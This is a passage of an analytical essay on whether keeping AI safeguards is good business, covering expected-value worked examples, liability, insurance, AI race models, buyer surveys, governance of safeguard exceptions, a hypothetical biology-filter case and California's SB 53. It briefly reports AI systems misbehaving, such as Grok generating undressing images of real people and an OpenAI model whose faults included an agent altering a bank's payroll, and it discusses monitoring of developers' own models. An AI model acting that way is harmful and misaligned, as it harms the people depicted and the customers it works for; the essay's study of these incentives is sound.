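
Cruise lost far more from its suspended permits than from its fines, while xAI has so far paid no large public penalty for the pictures Grok generated. Any general claim that safeguards are good business has to fit both companies, as well as developers that kept or weakened a safeguard and had no accident afterwards.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | What changed or stayed | Reason given | Who decided | What followed commercially | What nobody can infer |
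|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Marginal risk | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Nothing visible, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause | Whether using it would pay |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone and kept its existing filters and security | A collective-action problem and flaws in the old policy | Anthropic | Complaints from people who had relied on the promise | Whether a real pause would have ruined the company |
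| xAI's image tool | Grok didn't reliably refuse to undress real people until January 2026 | None for the missing limit, though xAI sold looser modes as "flexibility" | xAI, then under pressure from governments | More users, three short national blocks, lawsuits and a legal reserve that also covers other disputes | How many users came for the pictures and stayed |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic kept two limits on military use | Its values and the model's unreliability | Anthropic, while the government chose the punishment | A lost agreement worth up to $200 million and some lost customers, during rapid growth | Whether it would have grown faster by giving way |
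| OpenAI's 2026 slowdown | OpenAI paused training, added monitoring and shelved a model | Security failures and poor alignment results | OpenAI | Delays of weeks or months, after which it was still a leading competitor | Whether it could afford a much longer pause |
| Self-driving cars | Uber removed two backups, Cruise expanded fast and Waymo expanded more slowly | Technical conflicts at Uber, a market lead at Cruise | The companies, until regulators suspended permits | Uber sold its unit, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and Waymo grew | How much caution contributed, compared with money and technology |

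The two written policies provide little evidence about profits, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed only what they promised to do later. Among the other cases, Cruise is the clearest example of a company that lost by being careless. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the clearest example of a company that lost by keeping a safeguard. Cruise faced a regulator that could stop its sales within weeks, while Anthropic faced a customer that wanted the safeguard removed and could punish the company for keeping it.

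### A rule for the decision

Weakening a safeguard raises a developer's expected profit only if

*G* > Δ*p* × *L* + *D*.

*G* is the profit that weakening the safeguard adds, through lower computing bills, earlier launches or customers who disliked it. Δ*p* is the rise in the probability of a serious incident, and *L* is the private loss if one happens. *D* is the profit lost from customers who leave because the safeguard is weaker. Customers who would leave only after an incident belong in *L*, to avoid counting them twice.

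A hypothetical developer could add $200 million to its profit by removing a monitoring system. Removing it would raise the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points, and an incident would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. Cautious customers who know about the monitoring would also leave, which would cost the developer another $300 million in profit. Removing the system brings in $200 million and costs $400 million, so the developer should keep it.

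If customers can't see the system, they won't notice its removal, and the developer keeps their $300 million. Removing it then costs only $100 million and brings in $200 million. A developer that considers only profit will remove the system, even though doing so is as dangerous as before.

Other people may stand to lose much more than the developer. If an incident would do $50 billion of harm in total, the 2-point rise has an expected cost of $1 billion, of which the developer bears $100 million and everyone else $900 million.

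The hidden system would still pay for itself if the developer bore at least $10 billion of the harm, a fifth of the total instead of a tenth. It would also pay for itself at the original $5 billion if removing it raised the chance of an incident by at least 4 percentage points instead of 2. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare event precisely enough to rule out an error of two points.

These figures also show why famous scandals are a poor guide to what pays. If 50 developers each removed a hidden system like this one, about 49 of them would have no additional incident and would keep their $200 million. The other would lose $5 billion, and its case is the one people would hear about. Together, the 50 would gain $10 billion and lose $5 billion, while causing $50 billion of harm.

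Real decisions rarely come with such neat numbers, but the rule helps show what each one depended on. Uber saved perhaps $15 million a year by removing its second operators. If we assume, for illustration, that a fatal crash would cost Uber $1 billion, removing them paid only if it raised the yearly chance of such a crash by less than 1.5 percentage points. For Grok, *G* was probably small, because xAI could have made it refuse to undress real people and kept its other permissive modes. For Anthropic in February 2026, *G* was very large, because giving in to the Pentagon would have prevented the blacklisting.

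Competitors mostly affect *G*. When a rival drops a filter that annoys customers, a developer that keeps its own may lose more sales, so it has more to gain by dropping it too. The rival's decision doesn't change *L* much.

### Reputation and the customers who might leave

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the fear of losing customers would make firms deliver the quality they had promised, if no court could force them to. In their model, buyers can't check before they buy whether a product is better than some minimum quality. But if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying its high-quality product.

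Firms may cheat even if every buyer would hear about it. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, a firm earns nothing extra from future honest sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave and will cheat. Buyers can expect good quality only when the price is far enough above cost that the firm would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating once.

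An honest firm that earns *q* above its costs every year, forever, has future profits worth *q*/*r*, where *r* is the interest rate. A firm that cheats earns *c* once, a year from now, which is worth *c*/(1 + *r*) today. Honesty pays if

*c*/*q* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times an honest year's profit. That threshold is a strong deterrent, but it depends on the firm expecting many more years of honest profits. If it expects only two, the threshold falls to about 2. A developer whose leaders think the market will be decided by 2028 has much less reason to protect a reputation that takes decades to pay off.

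Klein and Leffler add that the price has to be higher still if information spreads poorly, if buyers forget, or if new buyers keep arriving who don't know a firm's past. The AI market has many new buyers. If customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, they blame the whole industry, and the firm that cheated bears only part of the loss.

The model also assumes that customers eventually find out what they bought. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) argues that this often isn't true of AI. Users can see an AI system's price and speed, but they may be unable to judge its reliability, or the later consequences of its errors, even after using it. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract may never learn that the summary left out a clause.

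Customers are even less likely to notice when a developer removes a safeguard that protects other people, such as a filter on questions about pathogens. If they did find out, they might not care enough to switch. *D* can be close to zero for either reason, and publishing more information solves only the first problem.

Competition can strengthen safety when an AI provider's customers suffer the damage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking loses the agency money or damages its reputation. The agencies can pay for additional safety training, which lowers their costs and helps them take business from each other. In the model, they generally spend more on safety than would maximize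 the industry's total profits.

The AI provider, on the other hand, may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it can't charge them for the full value. The model assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, and it leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies to reliability and not to filters against would-be terrorists.

### Harms larger than the company

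The private loss, *L*, has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that this limit can reduce the incentive to take precautions. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. Likewise, an electric utility worth $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

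In the worked example, the developer's $5 billion loss could be everything it owns. A law that made it liable for all $50 billion would then change nothing, because it would go bankrupt after the first $5 billion. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, Shavell found that a company with very few assets takes no care, and that beyond that point care increases with how much the company has to lose.

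The limit matters less for the largest AI companies. The owners of a company valued at more than $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in November, would bear whatever a court ordered for an ordinary accident. The limit would still protect them from most of the cost of an engineered pandemic. It would start protecting the owners of a start-up that has raised $50 million and released a capable model at a much lower level of damages.

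The difficulty of proving who caused a harm may limit a developer's losses more often than bankruptcy does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Grok's pictures were unusually easy to trace, but victims of a fraud that began with a chatbot's advice would seldom know that a chatbot was involved, let alone which one.

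Negligence law can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Suppose the hidden monitoring system in the worked example lowers the chance of an incident from 5% to 3%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected loss is $250 million without the system and $150 million with it, so removing it costs $100 million, less than the $200 million gain. Under negligence, the expected loss is $250 million without the system and nothing with it, so removing it costs $250 million, more than the gain, even though the developer could never pay for more than a tenth of the harm.

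This works only if a court would decide that reasonable care required the monitoring. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts look at what is reasonable, not merely what is common. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A developer that defends a missing safeguard by saying its rivals lack it too could fail for the same reason.

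Governments sometimes lower the private loss deliberately. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helped victims by making quick compensation more certain, but it didn't make an accident less harmful. If Congress capped AI developers' liability at $5 billion, even a company with $100 billion in the bank would face the incentives in the worked example.

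### When insurance helps

Liability insurance might make the developer bear the cost of the rest of the harm. Suppose the law required the developer to insure against the full $50 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost. If removing the monitoring raised the chance of an incident from 3% to 5%, the premium would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The developer would save $200 million on monitoring but pay $1 billion more for insurance, so it would keep the monitoring whether or not customers could see it.

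That depends on the insurer being able to check whether the monitoring is running. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then saves $200 million by removing the system and pays nothing more, because the insurer would bear the whole loss. Insurance then weakens the incentive to keep the system, since an uninsured developer would at least have its own $5 billion at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, similarly concluded that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

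Insurers can probably check some AI safeguards much more easily than others. They can confirm fairly easily that a filter is switched on, but judging whether staff take its alarms seriously overnight is much harder. Shavell similarly distinguished safety devices, which are cheap to verify, from the training of a nuclear plant's operators.

Developers have little reason to buy this much insurance voluntarily. A company with $5 billion that insured against a $50 billion harm would spend nine-tenths of the premium on losses it would otherwise never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore considers requiring frontier developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures. It cautions that the result would depend heavily on liability law and on how the requirement was written. Insurers might also lack the money to cover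 a catastrophe, as Anthropic warned its investors.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about commercial incentives. They argue that developers who document their safety decisions would reduce their liability and gain a competitive advantage. They cite nuclear industry research, conducted with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that good documentation could significantly lower a company's exposure and make insurance easier to get. But nuclear operators have inspectors and settled liability law. Until AI developers have them too, a detailed record of known dangers might help plaintiffs more than the company.

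### Races in which rivals skimp on safety

A developer may also weaken safeguards because it fears losing a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which *n* teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

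A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of a disaster if the team wins, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

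*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, for an 80% chance. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose complete safety, while five still run a 60% risk.

No team in this model is foolish, and each would prefer that all of them were careful. The model is the best theoretical support for competitive exceptions and for the shared rules that OpenAI and Anthropic now want. In the worked example, a race raises *G*. If keeping the monitoring would delay a launch and lose the developer another $300 million in sales, weakening would bring in $500 million and cost $400 million, so it would pay even though customers could see it.

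The model's assumptions suit a race to one decisive invention much better than an ordinary market. In the model, the winner takes everything, teams choose their level of safety only once, and safety always slows them down. AI companies have so far released new systems every few months, and a company that came second in September could lead in November. A company that expects many more rounds of competition has future sales to protect, as Klein and Leffler assumed.

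Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about each other's skill usually makes the teams less safe. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when they know each other's skill, because a leader with a rival just behind it cuts corners to stay ahead. That seems to count against OpenAI's proposal for common measurements of capability. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Both results could be right, because firms that have agreed to slow down need to see whether the others are complying, while firms with no agreement may use the same information to decide how much safety to give up.

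A race doesn't always make carelessness profitable. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled developers that copy whichever of their rivals is doing better. A developer that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast (here *s* stands for speed) but loses all its gains if a disaster happens. When skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

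- If the chance of disaster is above about 78%, precautions pay each developer individually.
- Between about 33% and 78%, developers skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them.
- Below about 33%, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk.

These thresholds are high because the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If it also included harm to everyone else, precautions would be worthwhile for society at a much lower risk, but the developers' incentives would stay the same. Private and public interests would therefore conflict over a wider range.

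Han and colleagues found that voluntary agreements could do better than punishing every risk-taker, provided that someone penalized developers who signed an agreement and then broke it. The White House accord appears to have no such penalty.

People may also cut corners in a race for reasons that these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and they became less safe when they fell behind. This suggests that a company's judgment about an exception could be at its worst just when it wants to use one, although a board of directors has more time, more advice and more to lose than a player in an experiment.

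### Evidence from many companies

*Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) combined 251 studies comparing how responsibly companies behave with how much money they make. It found an average correlation of about 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would account for less than 2% of the differences in financial results. Some of the correlation may also exist because profitable companies can better afford good works. The correlation was stronger for misdeeds that became public, which fits the histories of Uber and Cruise.

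Stock prices measure an incident's cost more directly. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the bad news, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from how they actually moved. The difference, called the abnormal return, reflects investors' combined guess about fines, lawsuits and lost customers, so it is an estimate of *L*.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents at American financial firms, and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the industry. A 21% loss would be devastating for a large bank, but that average comes from only five firms. It would be the same if four had lost 5% and the fifth had lost 85% for an unrelated reason.

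A larger body of evidence on computer security suggests the opposite. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found that incidents from 2012 to 2022 had no statistically significant effect on share prices across the market. Earlier research had found losses, but the newer analysis allows for wider price swings around an incident and for the tendency of shares to move together, both of which can make chance movements look like a reaction. Cyber incidents resemble many AI incidents in that much of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as customers whose data leaks. Some companies surely lost a lot, but investors don't seem to treat a typical breach as a serious financial event.

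A safety failure also hurts other businesses. Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues studied 27 large product recalls and 896 pairs of manufacturers and suppliers in *Contagion in the Supply Chain* (2025). The recalls hurt the suppliers' share prices too, especially when the suppliers depended heavily on the manufacturer for revenue. The effect was smaller for suppliers that had voluntarily disclosed their customers. Cloud providers and companies that build products on one developer's model could be similarly exposed, which gives them a reason to demand safeguards that the developer would not install for its own benefit.

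All these market studies begin with an incident that became public. They can't show how often a weaker safeguard leads to such an incident, or how much companies saved by going without the safeguard. So a company could know that a scandal would cost it 5% of its value and still not know whether to keep its filter.

### What AI buyers pay for

Surveys and choice experiments give a better idea of what customers want, though they mostly cover privacy and reliability. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

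From these choices, Zou calculated that users would pay an extra $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount for avoiding human review rose to $15.24. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

Customers may not reward every safeguard. Human review can be a safeguard, as when Anthropic's investigators follow up on suspicious use. If customers would pay about $134 a year, the largest of these figures, to keep reviewers out, some may leave a company because it monitors for misuse. Rivals with weaker safeguards would then gain customers by monitoring less, and *D* would be negative.

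People's behavior also differs from what they say. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. In a survey commissioned by the privacy company Usercentrics, 52% of consumers worldwide said they would pay more, by an average of 7%, for brands that were open about how they used AI with people's data, according to Bernama's *Usercentrics* (2026). Usercentrics sells privacy tools, so it has an interest in that result, and nobody in the survey had to pay anything.

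Greater trust doesn't always bring a larger market share either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness, but ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of users and Claude of only 7%. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its own users, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but not used it. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Claude's share was much higher in coding, at a third of users, which suggests that they chose it mainly for its ability.

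Patients may be more willing than chatbot users to reward visible protections. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues asked 340 American patients to choose between imaginary versions of a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight and evidence of added value each made patients about 13% to 18% more likely to accept the app. Information about how the maker managed safety risks mattered less.

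Part of that difference may come from the study's design. Only some labels mentioned regulatory approval, but every label described safety auditing, either proactive or reactive. Patients may have cared a good deal about auditing but had little reason to prefer one kind. Still, approval is easy to understand, and someone who can't evaluate an auditing procedure can rely on a regulator's evaluation. Regulatory approval could therefore give a hidden safeguard some of the commercial value of a visible one.

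None of these experiments measured what buyers would pay to protect strangers from an engineered virus or a hacked power grid. That is the main gap in the evidence, because frontier developers' safety frameworks focus largely on such harms.

### Where safety is good business

The claim that keeping safeguards is good business is most convincing when the customer is also the likely victim. A bank whose AI agent alters its payroll will notice, complain and switch to another developer. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of this kind, so OpenAI may have protected its profits as well as the public by shelving it.

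Safety can also pay when the victims are other people, if someone acts quickly on their behalf. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, but rarely by skimping on safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval before sale, heavy liability, damage to reputation, insurance, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. Most AI products don't face strict approval before sale, and the other pressures on them are weaker. Robotaxis are more like drugs in this respect because a state can withdraw a company's permit, as California did with Cruise.

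Protection against a developer's own models is somewhere in between. OpenAI has had a clear commercial reason to monitor its models since the Hugging Face break-in, but monitoring would have helped most before the break-in, when the company underestimated the danger.

The business case is weakest for safeguards against rare catastrophes, where *D* is close to zero and *L* is a small part of the total harm. Very little systematic evidence supports the claim that such a safeguard pays for itself, and a developer that says it can't afford one may be telling the truth.

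A long pause is also hard to defend as good business for a company acting alone, because having fewer incidents would probably not make up for losing its place at the frontier.

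## What a sound business justification would require

A developer that keeps a safeguard only because it is profitable has a reason to drop it as soon as it isn't. For example, a filter might cost $40 million a year in computing and bring in $50 million from cautious customers. If computing prices rise by half, the filter will cost $60 million, and the developer will have a business reason to remove it even though the danger it guards against hasn't changed.

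### A stronger case for keeping safeguards

The business case is more reliable if it counts rare losses properly. Suppose that removing a safeguard saves $30 million a year but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an incident that would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the developer should keep the safeguard. But there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten years would pass without the extra incident, and the managers who removed the safeguard would then appear to have saved the company $300 million. A board that judges safeguards by last year's results will therefore nearly always conclude that they were a waste of money.

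The length of the forecast also affects how much a safeguard is worth. At an interest rate of 5%, a company that expects to earn $2 billion a year for twenty years would lose future profits worth about $25 billion today if an incident ruined it. If the forecast stops after two years, the loss is less than $4 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of ruin by one percentage point is therefore worth up to $250 million a year under the longer forecast and less than $40 million under the shorter one.

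A developer can also make its safeguards visible to buyers, for example by letting outside testers publish their results. It could write a safeguard into its contracts, letting customers leave or claim compensation if it removed the safeguard. Such contract terms work best for protections that buyers already want, though a hospital network or a government might also pay for a clause covering pathogen safeguards.

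If customers won't punish a developer for removing a safeguard, the developer can set up its own financial penalty. In the earlier example of the hidden monitoring system, removal would have brought in $200 million and cost the developer $100 million in expected losses. If the developer had deposited $150 million with an independent trustee, to be forfeited if an auditor found the system switched off, removal would have lost it $50 million. Under the profit rule, the deposit has to exceed *G* − Δ*p* × *L* − *D* to make removal unprofitable.

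Governments can force a developer to pay for more of the harm it causes. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public should not be "forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves". A successful suit could turn some of that harm to the public into a loss for OpenAI.

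Even with these changes, the calculation can favor removing a safeguard. To rule that out for its most important protections, a developer has to set a minimum that doesn't depend on profit. It might promise never to sell a model that could help novices make biological weapons unless it has a filter that has withstood outside attack, and use commercial judgment to decide how much protection to add beyond that. Anthropic's promise to keep its existing biological protections regardless of what rivals do is a minimum of this kind. Its public safety goals are less firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that work on them can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and the company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

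A company can have a business reason to adopt such a minimum, even if it sometimes has to keep the filter at a loss and that particular decision has no business case. A shop that refunds any purchase without asking questions loses money on some refunds but gains customers who buy there because of the policy. If it refused every refund that lost money, the policy would soon stop attracting them. A developer's recruits, regulators and large customers may value a firm minimum in the same way.

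This reply depends on someone with commercial influence caring about the rule and believing that the developer will keep it. Perhaps too few customers care about a filter against pathogens. The minimum then rests on a moral reason, that a company shouldn't expose strangers to grave danger to make money. That reason is acceptable, and a developer would do better to give it openly than to exaggerate a sales forecast to support the same conclusion.

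### How an exception becomes an excuse

Chief executives answer for revenue and usually own shares. If they also decide whether a rival's conduct excuses a weaker safeguard, they have a personal stake in the answer. This can distort the decision even if nobody lies. For example, an analyst may have two defensible estimates of the share of attackers who could succeed with the rival's model instead, 70% and 95%, and a manager who is tired of customers' complaints will tend to find 95% more persuasive. The manager may also ask for a second study only when the first one is unwelcome.

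The facts about rivals are also hard to check. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a rival's model knows only that one request got through. The rival may be monitoring the account or about to close it. It has good reason not to describe such measures in detail, because doing so would help attackers avoid them.

Mistakes about rivals can spread. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a competitor has dropped its filter, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If that developer responds by removing its own filter, the other four can correctly cite a competitor without one.

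Outsiders will also have trouble telling whether a marginal-risk finding is sincere. Williams and Freund pointed out that an escape clause tempts a company to call its marginal risk small. A few signs would suggest that a commercial decision came before the finding:

- The company began its risk study after the sales department complained.
- It studies rivals' conduct only for safeguards that cost it money.
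- It relaxes its safeguards when rivals are careless but doesn't strengthen them when rivals improve.

None of these proves bad faith. Companies investigate what people complain about, and a complaint can reveal that a safeguard is useless. But if a developer would have kept the filter had it been free and bothered nobody, the developer has a commercial reason for removing it and should say so.

### What a developer should have to show

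A developer that wants to weaken a safeguard on business grounds should have evidence that the safeguard is hurting the business. Complaints aren't enough, because customers who complain often stay, and those who leave may do so over the price. For a low-risk safeguard, the company could relax it for a random sample of users and compare how many stay with other users. It can't responsibly do that with a filter against biological weapons, so it would have to rely on canceled contracts, customers' stated reasons for leaving, and tests of how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

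It should also show that **no other remedy** would work at less expense or with less loss of safety. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine, though it acknowledges that these take more technical effort than blunter methods. A developer that hasn't made that effort doesn't yet know whether it has to choose between serving its customers and keeping its safeguard.

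Commercial pressure can distort a risk estimate, so the company needs **a separate risk finding** from people who don't work from the sales forecast. One model is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organized argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. Lost revenue doesn't belong in that argument because it has no bearing on whether the system is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

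The separate finding won't help much if the head of sales can overrule it, so the final decision should belong to someone without a stake in it. The European Commission's code recommends that at least one executive who monitors risk have no responsibility for research or products, but that executive may still own shares. Anthropic sets a stricter standard for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Neither they nor their organization can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have family or romantic ties to anyone who works there. The organization also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. These reviewers only comment, however, and a sound justification would require people who meet the same standard to have the power to refuse to weaken a safeguard.

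**Publication** lets other people find mistakes in the developer's reasons. If a developer announces that it will remove a filter because a rival has no comparable safeguard, the rival can reply before the removal that it does have one. The announcement might draw attackers to the model, but they would probably discover the missing filter quickly anyway, and the developer can leave out technical details that would help them.

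The permission should also have **an expiry date**. A rival may go without a filter for only six weeks because of a rushed launch, but a developer that lowers its own standard in response could leave it lowered permanently if there is no deadline. OpenAI's governance framework already commits the company to recording foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A developer could go further and restore the safeguard automatically when such a condition occurs, or after six months, unless the same decision-makers renew the permission.

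These requirements would be excessive for minor adjustments. A company that wants its chatbot to tell ruder jokes doesn't need a panel of outside experts. The effort should depend on how much harm the safeguard might prevent, and when the safeguard is against mass-casualty weapons, even a small error in the risk estimate could lead to many deaths.

### A filter that refuses too many biologists

In a hypothetical case, a rival releases a model about as capable as a developer's own, but with no filter against biological misuse. The developer's filter wrongly refuses 60,000 (3%) of the 2 million biology questions it receives each month, and vaccine researchers can't get help with routine experiments. The sales department proposes removing the filter, arguing that anyone with bad intentions can now use the rival's model.

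**The evidence supports a loss of $6 million a year from the refusals, with some risk of more.** The developer makes $80 million a year in profit from biology customers, and the sales department describes all of it as at risk, but customers accounting for only $10 million of it have left. In exit interviews, those accounting for $6 million blamed the refusals, and the rest mentioned price.

**Exempting verified institutions is a cheaper remedy.** Nine-tenths of the wrong refusals affect 400 universities, hospitals and companies whose identity the developer can verify. Exempting them cuts wrong refusals to 6,000 a month, and retraining the filter on the remaining mistakes halves that to 3,000. Vetting the institutions and monitoring their accounts costs $2 million a year, a third of the documented loss. Anthropic already has exemptions of this kind for trusted users, with controls on who can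 get them. Such exemptions carry some risk, since a thief could steal a researcher's password, but far less than opening the model to everyone.

The proposal to remove the filter should fail here. Even if the exemptions proved unworkable, the developer would still have to consider the risk.

**The rival's carelessness doesn't make the risk negligible.** In a hypothetical case, 50 people a year try to use the developer's model for a biological attack, and the filter stops 45. If 80% of those 45 could get the same help from the rival, removing the filter would give the other nine help they couldn't otherwise get. If one in a thousand such people went on to kill 10,000 others, the expected toll would be 90 deaths a year. Even if 98% could use the rival's model, the expected toll would be nine.

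The 98% might not last either. The rival could add a filter next month, leaving the developer with the only unprotected model. Until then, an attacker could ask both models the same question and use each to correct the other's mistakes, so two unfiltered models may be more dangerous than one.

Removing the filter would probably be bad business too. All 45 people could get help from the developer's model, including those who would otherwise have gone to the rival. At one attack per thousand such people, that adds 4.5 percentage points to the yearly chance that somebody uses the developer's model in a mass killing. If such an attack would cost the developer $5 billion, the expected private loss is $225 million a year. If investigators traced only one attack in ten to the model, the expected loss would still be $22.5 million, nearly four times the lost profit.

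The decision should be made by people who don't stand to lose customers. The developer could send the proposal to outside biosecurity experts with the power to reject it, and publish their reasons. The rival might then reply that it monitors for suspicious accounts instead of filtering answers, which would change the comparison between the two companies' safeguards. If the experts approved a change, it should expire after a few months, or as soon as the rival introduced a filter.

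The decision would be harder if refusals were driving away most of the developer's customers instead of a few, and if the rival had released its model's weights, which nobody could recall. The business harm would then be serious, and nearly all attackers could have an alternative. But some would-be attackers couldn't run a large model themselves, and the developer could still limit advanced biology help to verified institutions. If it could survive only by selling unfiltered help with pathogens to anonymous users, it would have a business reason to remove the filter, but not an adequate justification.

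Some changes would be justified. For example, if the filter blocks questions about how to store vaccines, and outside experts find that the answers give no meaningful help to an attacker, the developer can stop blocking those questions. It would win back customers without having to argue that someone else would have caused the harm anyway.

### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If such a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

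So the law requires publication but none of the other five things a developer should have to show. It doesn't specify what the justification must contain, so "our customers complained" might be enough. A developer can also make the change and explain it up to a month later. In the invented case, the developer might not have to explain at all. If its framework promises only "appropriate" protection against biological misuse, it could remove the filter and claim the framework hasn't changed.

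The law also requires a report on each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. But the developer describes in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. It could argue that changing a filter doesn't modify the model, because the filter is separate software.

SB 53 is stricter about comparisons with rivals' models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind involves expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Under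 this exemption, a developer can cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that an answer adds no catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company that invented a marginal-risk finding to cover a commercial decision could violate this rule. A company that made a reasonable finding but didn't disclose its motive probably wouldn't. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which gives the state some chance of learning what happened inside the company.

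The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is half of what the hypothetical developer would spend each year on vetting institutions, so the penalty alone would deter few large companies. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A government customer that wants fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did, might be able to use contract terms to avoid parts of the law.

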